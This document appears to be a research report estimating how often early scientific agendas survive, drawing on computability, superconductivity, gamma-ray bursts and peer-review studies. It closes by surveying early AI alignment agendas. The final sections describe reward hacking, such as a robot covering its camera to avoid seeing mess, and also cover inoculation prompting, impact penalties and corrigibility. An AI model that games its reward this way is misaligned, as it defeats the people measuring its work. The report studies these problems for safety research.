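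In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A finite table specifies what the machine does next, given its internal state and the symbol in front of it. To add one to a row of strokes, for instance, it moves right until it reaches a blank square, prints a stroke there and stops.

Emil Post independently described almost the same thing in 1936, with a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them. In the early 1920s he had also devised "normal systems", though he did not publish this work at the time. These systems remove a string of letters from the front of a word and add another at the end. For example, a rule that removes "ab" and adds "c" turns "abba" into "bac".

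### Why the definitions agreed and Gödel preferred Turing's

Two models of computation are equivalent if each can simulate the other. A Turing machine can store a lambda expression on its tape and make the substitutions one by one, and a lambda expression can represent the tape and update it at each step. Church and Kleene proved that the lambda calculus and general recursion give the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines do too. Later proofs showed the same for Post's systems.

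The agreement was not guaranteed, since primitive recursion was too narrow, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* reports that Herbrand's original suggestion was too broad on an ordinary reading. Herbrand asked that the equations defining a function have a single solution. He suggested proving this by strictly constructive methods, which might also have supplied a way to calculate the function's values. If any kind of proof is allowed, the definition includes functions that no one can calculate.

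The equivalence of the definitions did not prove them right, because they could all have been wrong in the same way. Gödel called Church's proposal to use the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and was not convinced that his own recursive functions covered every case. Church argued that any calculation is a series of steps in some system of logic, and that each step is recursive. But he gave little reason to think that every possible step must be recursive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* quotes his reply to one sceptic, that a counterexample would require "an utterly new principle of logic". Church had not ruled out such a principle, though it would be surprising.

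Turing instead analysed what a person does when calculating. They can distinguish only a finite number of symbols, see a limited number of squares at once, and shift attention a limited distance. Each step depends only on the symbols in view and their state of mind, of which there are finitely many. Turing showed that a machine can reproduce every step. This analysis persuaded Gödel, and Church agreed that it made it more obvious that the definition was correct. *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) cites the logician Hao Wang's recollection that Gödel treated Turing's paper as the definitive work. In a dialogue by Alex and Elizabeth, Alex hopes that agent foundations, the theory of what agents are, will find a framework that wins people over in the same way.

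Gödel later questioned whether the number of states of mind must be finite, since minds keep developing. This objection seems stronger against the claim that all thought is computation than against Turing's account of following fixed rules.

### Rival mechanisms and equivalent definitions

The mechanisms proposed for superconductivity mostly excluded one another. If lattice vibrations pair the electrons in lead, the electrons are not sliding through it as a rigid crystal. But the definitions of computability were attempts to describe the same set of functions, so any two that succeeded had to agree. Physical theories can also be compatible if they answer different questions, which is why the Londons' theory and the Ginzburg–Landau theory survived alongside BCS theory.

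Of the twelve mechanisms in the table below, one survived as core, three survived in part and eight left nothing specific behind. Schmalian set out to describe failures, so this list is less biased towards successes than the one for heat. It is still incomplete, since Hoddeson names Pauli, Walter Elsasser and Yakov Frenkel among others who tried to explain superconductivity. The three descriptive theories did better, with two surviving as core and one in part.

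Four of the five approaches to computability survived as core. If those four equivalent definitions count as one answer in different notations, the count becomes one of two. Gödel's equations would also score lower under a stricter standard, because textbooks have replaced them with more convenient definitions. The table leaves out Hilbert's hope for a general decision method, which Church and Turing proved impossible in 1936, because it was a goal and not a definition.

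| Agenda | Date | Verdict at the time | Outcome | Descent or rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole chains (Thomson) | 1915 | A preliminary sketch | Did not survive | None |
| Electron lattice (Lindemann, Bohr, Kronig) | 1915 to 1932 | Bloch objected, and Bohr withdrew his paper | Did not survive | None |
| Filaments (Kamerlingh Onnes) | 1921 | A preliminary sketch | Did not survive | None |
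| Molecular chains (Einstein) | 1922 | Refuted by the lead and tin experiment | Did not survive | None |
| Spontaneous currents (Bloch, Landau) | Early 1930s | Refuted by Bloch's theorem | Survived in part, as Landau's method | Descent, through Ginzburg and Landau |
| Trapped currents (Brillouin) | 1933 | Ruled out in 1934 | Did not survive | None |
| Lattice distortions (Bardeen) | 1941 | Bardeen knew that the numbers were wrong | Survived in part, as the link to the lattice | Descent, through Bardeen's later work |
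| Condensed electron pairs (Ogg, Schafroth) | 1946 to 1957 | Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer distanced themselves from it | Survived in part | Partly descent |
| Localised electrons (Heisenberg) | 1947 | London argued that it could not work | Did not survive | None |
| Net momentum from ionic forces (Born, Cheng) | 1948 | London strongly disagreed | Did not survive | None |
| Magnetic exchange (London) | 1948 | Offered as an alternative to Heisenberg's theory | Did not survive | None |
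| Lattice vibrations (Fröhlich, Bardeen; completed as BCS theory) | 1950 to 1957 | Supported by the isotope effect, but Feynman could not solve it | Survived as core | Descent |
| Two-fluid model (Gorter, Casimir) | 1934 | Still the prevailing model in the 1950s | Survived in part, as an approximation | Descent |
| London theory | 1935 | Gained experimental support by 1950 | Survived as core | Descent |
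| Ginzburg–Landau theory | 1950 | Not cited in the main BCS paper | Survived as core | Descent |
| Primitive recursion (Skolem, Gödel) | From 1923 | Ackermann showed that it was too narrow | Survived in part, as a smaller class of functions | Descent |
| General recursion (Herbrand, Gödel) | 1934 | Gödel doubted that it covered every case | Survived as core | Descent, through Kleene |
| Lambda calculus (Church, Kleene, Rosser) | Early 1930s | Gödel found it unsatisfactory as a definition | Survived as core | Descent |
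| Turing machines | 1936 | Persuaded Gödel and impressed Church | Survived as core | Descent |
| Post's systems | 1920s to 1940s | Church reviewed the 1936 version unfavourably | Survived as core | Partly descent; others rediscovered the unpublished work |

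## What survival rate do these cases support?

The tables for heat, heredity, AI, complexity science, superconductivity and computability contain 53 agendas. Three, all in complexity science, are still undecided. Of the other 50, 21 survived as core (42%) and 19 survived in part, so 40 (80%) left at least something in the later consensus. The sample is small and the scoring is this report's own, so another reader of the same histories would score some agendas differently. Mizrahi's 15% is a different measure, the failure rate among theories that had mostly won acceptance already.

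| Field | Settled agendas | Core | In part | Did not survive | Core share | At least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 71% | 100% |
| Heredity | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% | 100% |
| AI | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Complexity science | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 83% |
| Superconductivity | 15 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 20% | 47% |
| Computability | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| All | 50 | 21 | 19 | 10 | 42% | 80% |

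Eight of the ten failures come from superconductivity, where the main source is Schmalian's paper on failed theories. Without that field, 18 of 35 agendas survived as core (51%) and 33 of 35 survived at least in part (94%). The remaining 6% is an implausibly low failure rate, probably because historians of the other fields had less reason to write about agendas that disappeared.

Other ways of pooling the fields change the totals less. Giving each field equal weight raises the core share to 49%, because superconductivity then counts for less. Adding Priestley's seven electrical theories lowers it to 39%.

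The scores do not measure importance. Landau's 1933 theory of superconductivity was wrong and survived only in part, as a method. But physicists have since used that method to describe liquid crystals, the critical point of water and the expansion of the very early universe.

### From a count to an estimate

A raw share can mislead when the sample is small. Someone who had followed a single agenda and seen it survive would not conclude that all agendas do. Laplace, who also measured caloric by melting ice, worked out a standard correction. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If s of n agendas then survive, the probability of each possible rate p becomes proportional to

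p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

and the mean of this distribution is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The result is the same as adding one survivor and one failure to the count. For example, three survivors among twenty agendas give 4/22, or 18%, instead of 15%. The correction hardly matters for the fifty agendas here, where the estimates are 22/52 (42%) for core survival and 41/52 (79%) for survival at least in part. Under the distribution, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between 29% and 56% for core survival, and between 67% and 89% for survival at least in part.

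These ranges are too narrow because the calculation assumes that the agendas succeed or fail independently. Ruhmkorff illustrates the problem with the detective Hercule Poirot. If the first five suspects have convincing alibis, Poirot becomes more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Similarly, the success of one rival theory rules out the others. Agendas can also succeed together, as the equivalent definitions of computability did.

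Medical researchers face a similar problem when they assign whole clinics, instead of individual patients, to a treatment. Patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient provides less new information. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each clinic, and ρ is the share of all the variation between patients that comes from differences between clinics. Even a ρ of 0.01 more than triples the standard error if each clinic has 1,000 patients. Dividing the sample size n by the design effect gives the effective sample size,

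n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

which is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. With fields in place of clinics and agendas in place of patients, suppose there are 40 agendas, eight in each field, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.1, so the forty agendas carry the information of about thirteen.

Medical data can help us choose a reasonable value of ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) reports ρ for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 medical practices. It was only 0.011 for body mass index, since patients' weight has little to do with which doctor they see. It was 0.288 for whether a patient had received a particular blood test on time, which depends largely on the practice. Agendas are probably more like the blood test, because the same community of researchers decides which agendas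 in its field survive.

Littenberg and MacLean's method also estimates ρ from the pooled table, at 0.13 for core survival and 0.28 for at least partial survival. Six fields are too few for either estimate to be precise, so 0.3 is a sensible, slightly cautious choice.

The six fields average 8.3 settled agendas each, which makes the design effect 3.2 and the effective sample size about 16. Allowing for the fields' unequal sizes lowers this to about 14. The 95% range widens to 21% to 67% for core survival and 53% to 93% for survival at least in part. If all the agendas in a field always had the same outcome, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be only six, one for each field.

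### Why the true rate is probably lower

Correlation widens the range but barely moves its centre. The six fields were not selected at random, which could also shift the centre, mostly in one direction. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, considers case studies good for suggesting hypotheses but shares Faust and Meehl's objection to using them as tests.

Four of the fields (heat, heredity, superconductivity and computability) are in the count partly because they reached a consensus. If a third of comparable fields never reach one, an agenda's chance of core survival would be two-thirds of 42%, or 28%, when judged before anyone knows whether its field will reach a consensus. The one-third is only an illustration, since nobody has counted such fields.

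Complexity science is the only unsettled field in the tables, and its three undecided agendas have little effect on the core share. The share ranges from 40% if they all count as failures to 45% if they all count as core survivors.

The survival statistics that Ruhmkorff recommends would handle unfinished cases better. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) applies them to software projects. It counts a project as abandoned if nobody has changed its code for six months, and compares average lifetimes within a 15-year window. Historians could similarly track how long people kept publishing on an agenda. But an inactivity rule like this might have recorded neural networks as abandoned in the 1970s, and an agenda can stay active for decades without entering a consensus.

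Forgotten failures probably inflate the rate more than anything else. A nearly complete list of proposed models exists for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy radiation from space. *A Century of Gamma Ray Burst Models* (Nemiroff, 1993) lists 118 models published in journals by the end of 1992. Most of them placed the bursts in the disk of our galaxy. But in September 1991, the team behind a satellite instrument called BATSE reported that the bursts came about equally from every direction, which the disk models could not easily explain. Later measurements confirmed that the bursts come from distant galaxies, where only about thirty of the 118 models had placed them. The core survival rate on this list therefore cannot be much above a quarter.

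The survival rate is probably far lower. In *How Far Away Are Gamma-Ray Bursters?*, Bohdan Paczyński reasoned that if 99 of 100 published theories are wrong, most likely all 100 are. This was too pessimistic. In 2017 astronomers observed a burst from two merging neutron stars, the very dense remnants of dead stars. Five of the listed models had proposed such collisions, including one of Paczyński's own. Those five are 4% of the list, though a few others also anticipated parts of the modern account. More models may have survived in part, since Nemiroff suggested that some might explain a rarer kind of burst.

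Few later histories would describe all 118 models, so the best available check is to use only lists that people drew up at the time. Four of these are complete enough to score:

- Priestley's list of electrical theories has one core survivor in seven.
- Traill and Bailly's comparison of views about heat has one in three.
- Delage's survey of heredity has about two in twenty.
- The Dartmouth proposal has three in seven.

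Seven of these 37 entries (19%) are core survivors, less than half the share in the main tables. Most of the difference comes from Delage, who contributes more than half of the entries. With the same allowance for correlation, the 37 entries count as about eight independent cases, and the 95% range is roughly 5% to 55%.

Contemporary lists also have gaps. Priestley left out theories that their authors soon dropped, which raises the 19% survival rate, but Delage left out Mendel, which lowers it.

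Hindsight also tends to inflate the survival rate, because people who know the right answer notice whatever resembles it. Schmalian notes that theories emerge quite differently from how textbooks present them. For example, Kronig's theory of superconductivity was wrong, but it described an electron crystal in quantum-mechanical terms two years before Eugene Wigner's better-known work on it. A sympathetic historian could call Kronig a pioneer, but no one would have looked for a forerunner if Wigner's idea had failed.

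An agenda's score can rise or fall depending on when it is scored. McAllister quotes the philosopher Peter Clark's verdict that the kinetic theory of gases progressed at first, degenerated after 1880 and recovered after 1905. The recovery came when the theory correctly predicted the size of Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Someone who scored the theory in 1895 might have given it only partial credit.

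Splitting or merging agendas can also raise or lower the rate. In eleven of Nemiroff's models, a comet or asteroid encounters a neutron star. Counting these as one agenda would shorten his list to 108 and remove ten failures. In the main tables, the obvious mergers remove successes instead. If Rumford, Herapath and Joule counted as one agenda, and the four equivalent definitions of computability as another, the core share would fall from 42% to 36% (16 of 45).

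### Strict and generous scoring

The scoring can be made stricter or more lenient. Strict scoring lowers six doubtful cases from core survivors to partial ones: Carnot's engine theory, de Vries's pangenes, biometry, the size of a calculation, self-improvement and general recursion. It also gives no credit for ideas that later researchers mostly rediscovered for themselves, which removes Herapath and Waterston's theory of gases and two Dartmouth topics, language and randomness. Mendel keeps full credit because geneticists after 1900 worked from his paper.

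Bardeen's 1941 theory of lattice distortions also no longer counts as a partial survival. He had concluded that electrons in good superconductors interact strongly with the crystal lattice. Schmalian points out that BCS theory implies the same thing, but for very different reasons.

Under a generous scoring, six partial survivors count as core because a broad version of each idea is now standard. They are Nägeli's hereditary substance, Wiener's feedback, the condensed electron pairs of Ogg and Schafroth, and the Dartmouth topics on computers, language and abstractions. Four failures also get partial credit. Expert systems get it because businesses still use hand-written rules. Kronig's electron crystal, London's magnetic exchange and Einstein's molecular chains get it because these theories of superconductivity resemble something in later physics. Schmalian, for example, compares Einstein's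 chains to waves that travel along certain one-dimensional conductors.

| Scoring | Core | 95% range | At least in part | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14 of 50 (28%) | 11% to 55% | 36 of 50 (72%) | 45% to 89% |
| As in the tables | 21 of 50 (42%) | 21% to 67% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 53% to 93% |
| Generous | 27 of 50 (54%) | 30% to 76% | 44 of 50 (88%) | 62% to 97% |

All the ranges use a ρ of 0.3. They account for chance and correlation but not for biases in how the agendas came to be listed, so the true rate for all early agendas could easily be lower.

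### Which statements hold under every scoring?

Under all three scorings, most of the fifty agendas survived at least in part, and every field had at least one core survivor. The first result may hold only for agendas that later historians found worth describing, since only three of Priestley's seven theories survived even in part. The second depends on including late arrivals, since a list of electrical theories from 1740 would have had no core survivor.

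Research agendas that give incompatible answers to the same question do badly however strictly one scores them, and their survival rate mostly reflects how many rivals there were. Of the twelve proposed mechanisms for superconductivity, one survived as core under the strict scoring and two under the generous one. But two of the three theories that described superconductivity without proposing a mechanism survived as core under every scoring.

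The typical agenda's core survives under generous scoring but not under strict scoring, though both ranges include 50%. The choice of list matters even more. For an agenda that historians still discuss, about two in five is a fair starting estimate of core survival. One in five is more reasonable for an agenda taken from a list made at the time, which is the closer comparison for anyone assessing a new agenda.

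## Could researchers tell at the time which agendas would last?

Judging by the case tables, researchers were poor at telling which agendas would last. The agendas they favoured survived as core parts of the consensus about as often as the ones they dismissed or ignored. In modern studies of grants and journals, by contrast, experts have judged better than chance on average, though they often missed the most influential work. But nearly all of these studies come from established fields, where experts share standards that researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field lack.

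### The verdicts in the case tables

The tables record what other researchers thought of most agendas before the outcome was clear. Sorting the 50 settled agendas by these verdicts gives:

| Verdict at the time | Agendas | Core | In part | Did not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 14 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Dismissed or ignored | 23 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Mixed, or no clear verdict | 13 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

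Of the favoured agendas, 43% survived as core, compared with 48% of those that researchers dismissed or ignored. With so few cases, this difference means little. Expert systems were the only favoured agenda to disappear altogether. Some of the classifications are debatable. Catastrophe theory counts as favoured because it was popular before mathematicians attacked it, and several negative verdicts come from a single critic.

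The experts did much better in superconductivity than in the other five fields. Two of the three superconductivity proposals they favoured survived as core, while only one of the nine they rejected or overlooked did, the Ginzburg–Landau theory. In the other fields, only 4 of the 11 favoured agendas survived as core, compared with 10 of the 14 dismissed ones.

One reason is that Schmalian was looking for failures, whereas historians of heat and heredity tend to mention a dismissed idea only if it was later accepted. Another is that physicists after 1926 had quantum mechanics, which Bloch used to prove that some of the proposals could not work. The tables don't show how much each reason contributed, but the first could probably account for most of the difference.

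Popular accounts of neglected geniuses have the same bias. *Science advances one funeral at a time*, an online post addressed to AI alignment researchers, lists eight scientists whose colleagues mocked or ignored them before they were vindicated. One reader replied that most of the exciting claims they had seen experts dismiss, such as neutrinos travelling faster than light, were false. Another objected to the inclusion of Alfred Wegener, who proposed in the early twentieth century that continents drift. Geologists had good reasons to reject his mechanism, and the modern theory of plate tectonics uses a different one. On the four-point scale, Wegener's agenda would survive only in part.

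### Do grant reviewers' scores predict results?

A fairer test would follow every judgement a group of experts made, including the forgettable ones. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha came close by studying 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Committees of specialists rank the applications in their area and give each a percentile score, where 0 is best. The NIH then funds them roughly in order until the money runs out.

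Li and Agha looked only at funded grants, because funding itself helps people publish. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. After these adjustments, grants scored ten points worse had about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer patents, and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% of their year. The reviewers had evidently noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

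However, results vary widely between grants. The median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total, while the mean was 291 because a few grants led to far more. If citations follow a log-normal distribution with these values, and two grants are ten points apart, the one with the better score will collect more citations only about 53% of the time. The figure would be somewhat higher for similar applicants in the same field, since part of the variation comes from differences between fields and people.

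This helps to explain why *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. Among the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the score poorly predicted which would be productive. An earlier study of 1,492 grants for heart, lung and blood research had found no correlation. Reviewers can be right on average across 100,000 grants and still be of little help in choosing between two good applications. The NIH often funds only about one application in ten, so many of its decisions are between good applications.

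Neither analysis shows what the rejected applicants would have achieved. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically turns down high-potential work, because funded grants with better scores tended to produce more highly cited papers. But NIH officials occasionally fund an application with a score worse than 50. These exceptions, about 1% of the sample, did better than their scores suggested, so someone other than the reviewers had spotted their promise.

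### What happened to rejected papers?

Rejected papers are easier to track than rejected grants because authors can send them elsewhere. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts that three leading medical journals received in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rejected ones.

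The three journals' editors and reviewers judged papers reasonably well on average. *In This Issue* (2015), a summary in the journal that published the study, reports that papers the editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But the three journals rejected the 14 most-cited papers.

Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a critical blog post, argues that this is less surprising than it sounds. The journals accepted only 6.2% of manuscripts. If they had chosen at random, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been

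(1 − 0.062)^14 ≈ 0.41

The post adds that editors rejected 12 of the 14 papers without sending them to reviewers, so these cases provide little evidence about peer review. The rejections may not have been mistakes either, since an editor can turn down a good paper because it does not suit the journal's readers.

Even so, the journals were probably not much better than random at recognising the papers that would be cited most. If each of the 14 had had a 30% chance of acceptance, about five times the usual rate, the journals would have had a less than 1% chance of rejecting them all. Nothing suggests, though, that the journals were biased against these papers.

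Rejected papers also do worse on average in other fields. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers earned about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* examined a journal of social simulation, where accepted papers averaged 34.4 citations and rejected papers that were published in other journals averaged 13.7. These comparisons may slightly overstate how well editors judged the papers, because appearing in a better-known journal can itself attract citations.

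### Papers that wait decades for recognition

Siler and colleagues followed their papers for about ten years, which would have been too short for Mendel. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for late recognition in more than a century of publications, covering 22 million papers that had each been cited at least once. They gave every paper a score,

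B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ)/max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations the paper received in year t, and ℓₜ is the height that year of a straight line from its first-year count to its highest yearly count. The sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One that has no citations for its first four years and then gets 8 in the next falls short of the line by 0, 2, 4 and 6, so it scores 12. Long neglect followed by a high peak gives a very large score.

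The scores form a continuous range, with no gap between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties". One of the highest belongs to a 1901 paper by the biometrician Karl Pearson on a method now called principal component analysis, which began to attract many citations only around 2002. Citations to a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide rose sharply in 2007.

A lack of citations doesn't always mean neglect, because researchers can use a method for decades without citing the paper that introduced it. The study also can't show how many papers deserved attention and never got it. But it suggests why some experts overlook important work. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The specialists who first read such a paper may correctly judge its value to their own work but not foresee who else will need it. Mendel's first readers,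 who were interested in hybrids, were in a similar position.

### Do new ideas have to wait for their opponents to die?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents die and younger scientists who learned it early in life replace them, rather than because the opponents change their minds. If Planck's principle is correct, scientists' judgments of new ideas at the time may depend more on their ages than on the evidence.

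Direct tests mostly count against Planck's principle, the idea that older scientists resist new theories. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined how several dozen British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution in the decade after he published *On the Origin of Species*. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution. In 1988 Peter Messeri found that older geologists had adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Hektoen International quotes the philosopher K. Brad Wray as calling the principle "a myth". However, both tests concern theories that were eventually accepted, so they can't show whether older scientists ever suppressed a good idea so thoroughly that nobody now remembers it.

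Younger researchers seem more willing to try new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analyzed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas, especially when a young first author worked with an experienced senior one. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer) describes a similar pattern, in which older scientists more often combine familiar work in new ways. But many new ideas fail, so being more willing to try them doesn't show that younger researchers could tell which would last.

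Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a different version of Planck's idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. They then compared how publishing changed in these scientists' small research areas with how it changed in similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the area, and everyone else published about 9% more. The increase was largest for influential work, with the number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rising by about 38% and the number in the bottom quarter falling slightly. Most of the new authors came from outside the area and had not been the star's competitors.

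The stars do not seem to have deliberately blocked outsiders. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on NIH grant committees, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in their own area. If so, some good ideas never reach the experts who might judge them. But the outsiders who did enter mostly worked on the area's existing questions and did not overturn its accepted theories.

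### Can AI models do better?

Language models have done well on some short-range forecasts. In 2024 the neuroscientist Bradley Love's group showed models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, and the neuroscientists 63%. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested forecasts about AI research by asking which of two proposed methods had performed better on standard benchmarks. For language-processing methods, experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while a model trained for the task was right 64% of the time.

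Both tests concern a single result that becomes available quickly, whereas an agenda can take fifty years to succeed. Past agendas are also difficult to use as a test because ordinary models have been trained on texts that describe the outcomes. A fair test might be to train a model only on texts from before 1895 and have it rank the theories of heredity in Delage's survey.

### Judging work without shared standards

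Azoulay and colleagues say that biomedicine suited their study partly because its researchers work within a settled framework. Most of the other evidence on peer review also comes from medicine. NIH reviewers apply the same five criteria to every application, including significance and approach, yet often disagree. In a field that has no settled framework yet, researchers also disagree about what the criteria should be. Focke, for example, treated Mendel's ratios as a detail in 1881, though a geneticist in 1910 would have considered them strong evidence.

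Citations are also a less useful measure in unsettled fields. They reflect what other researchers find valuable, so a reviewer who shares the current fashion will appear to have predicted well. By this measure, someone who recommended symbolic AI over neural networks in 1970 would have looked right for the next fifteen years. Li and Agha's modest correlation may therefore overstate how well experts in such fields can foresee the eventual consensus.

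However, the NIH grants had all passed a demanding selection, so the differences between them were small and hard to see. Early agendas differ much more, and some fail in obvious ways. Kamerlingh Onnes refuted Einstein's theory of superconductivity with one experiment on lead and tin. Experts without a paradigm can still recognise such clear failures, and they are probably better at that than at picking the eventual winner.

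### Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes led to new predictions, some of which turned out to be correct, and degenerating if its supporters only adjusted it to fit facts that others had already found. But a degenerating programme can recover, as the kinetic theory of gases did after 1905, so Lakatos thought only hindsight could settle which programme had been better.

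The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that such a standard doesn't help researchers decide when to abandon a programme. If supporters of a programme that has been degenerating for ten years may reasonably wait for it to recover, they may just as reasonably wait for eleven years, or thirty. A deadline would make the standard useful, but any particular deadline would be arbitrary and would have ended some programmes just before they recovered.

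Lakatos argued that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme if they are honest about its record, while journals and funders may reasonably refuse to support it. This advice is more useful to funders than to scientists. Refusing support also makes the judgement against a programme partly self-fulfilling, since a programme without money or journals is less likely to recover. After 1969, work on perceptrons continued mostly outside AI, and it is hard to know how much sooner neural networks would have returned with steady funding.

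In 1977 Laudan, who later compiled the list of discarded theories, offered a way around the problem by separating accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue another that is solving problems faster. For example, an old approach might have solved 100 problems and be solving one more a year, while a new one has solved five and is solving four more a year. A scientist could rely on the old one while working on the new one, which would take about 32 years to catch up at those rates.

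This distinction makes some verdicts in the case tables look more reasonable. When Gödel called Church's use of the lambda calculus unsatisfactory, he was rejecting it as a definition of computability, which did not imply that logicians should stop studying it. Kelvin likewise kept Carnot's principle in 1849 while taking Joule's experiments seriously. For some of the 11 dismissed agendas that survived as core, the dismissal was therefore not an error about what was worth pursuing.

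Laudan's rule is harder to apply than the example suggests, because researchers in an unsettled field disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving one. The rule also requires a record of recent progress. Waterston's theory of gases had none while it sat in the Royal Society's archive, and neural networks had little in the 1970s. Meehl's proposed scores have the same limitation because they require a series of experiments. Both methods work best for agendas that already have enough people and money to produce results.

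## What has become of the early agendas in AI alignment?

AI alignment has no consensus yet, so nearly all of its early agendas count as undecided. Four documents published between 2014 and 2020 together propose thirteen distinct agendas. About half of these still had recognisable successors in 2025, and the rest had mostly faded. Nobody has decisively refuted any of them. Training AI systems on human feedback is the one method that has clearly become ordinary practice, and it appears in the four documents mainly as a component of other proposals.

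### Have the agendas "changed completely"?

Some insiders describe a much faster turnover. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) indexes all the active work its compilers could find. One compiler recalled that, about five years earlier, people had warned newcomers that the field was pre-paradigmatic. This compiler wrote that the warning was right because "in the intervening 5 years, the live agendas have changed completely".

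This is an exaggeration. The same index describes one active agenda as "debate 2.0", after a 2018 proposal. A later edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), still has entries for debate and for at least three older lines of work.

Some of the apparent turnover is relabelling. Arb Research divides the field into about 70 agendas and says that its categories are specific to the year. Its main division used to be between controlling AI systems and understanding them, but in 2025 it switched to whether a method looks inside the model. Its index also grew from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers looked harder.

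Arb Research tries to record work that did not succeed, but its "graveyard" has only two entries: half of the research at Meta's FAIR laboratory, and the "science of evals", or research on how to test AI systems properly. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and impact measures, all prominent around 2018, have no entries there or among the active agendas. They seem to have faded without anyone recording it, much as the short-lived electrical theories dropped out of Priestley's list. But Arb Research warns against reading much into omissions, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that work has stopped.

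### Five problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described five ways a machine learning system could cause accidents. Many of its examples involve a cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, called reward.

- Side effects: the robot may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer.
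- Reward hacking: if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may cover its camera.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from a few checks.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed problems rather than answers, as the Dartmouth proposal did, so its topics were unlikely to disappear. Researchers were already studying two of them, safe exploration and distributional shift, and would have continued without the paper.

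Reward hacking is now one of the most active topics in alignment research. In a recent method called inoculation prompting, developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training. A model that cheats is then following instructions, which seems to make it less likely to misbehave in other ways later. Arb Research reports that most of the industry funds this work.

The side-effects problem has done worse. Its best-known answers were impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world too much. In a version by Alex Turner and colleagues, the robot maximises

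reward − λ × (average change in its ability to achieve other goals)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that breaking the vase saves time worth 2 points of reward. It also lowers the robot's ability to achieve one unrelated goal from 10 to 4, and leaves a second goal unaffected. The average change is 3, so with λ = 1 the robot does better by going around the vase. The result depends on which other goals the designer includes, and a large λ can stop the robot from doing anything useful. Arb Research lists one paper from 2025 that deals partly with measuring impact, but Turner's own entries are on other subjects, such as steering language models.

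### MIRI's agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wanted a mathematical theory of agents before anyone built a very capable one. Its 2014 agenda covered how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, reason about mathematics it has not yet worked out, and trust a successor more intelligent than itself. It also included corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

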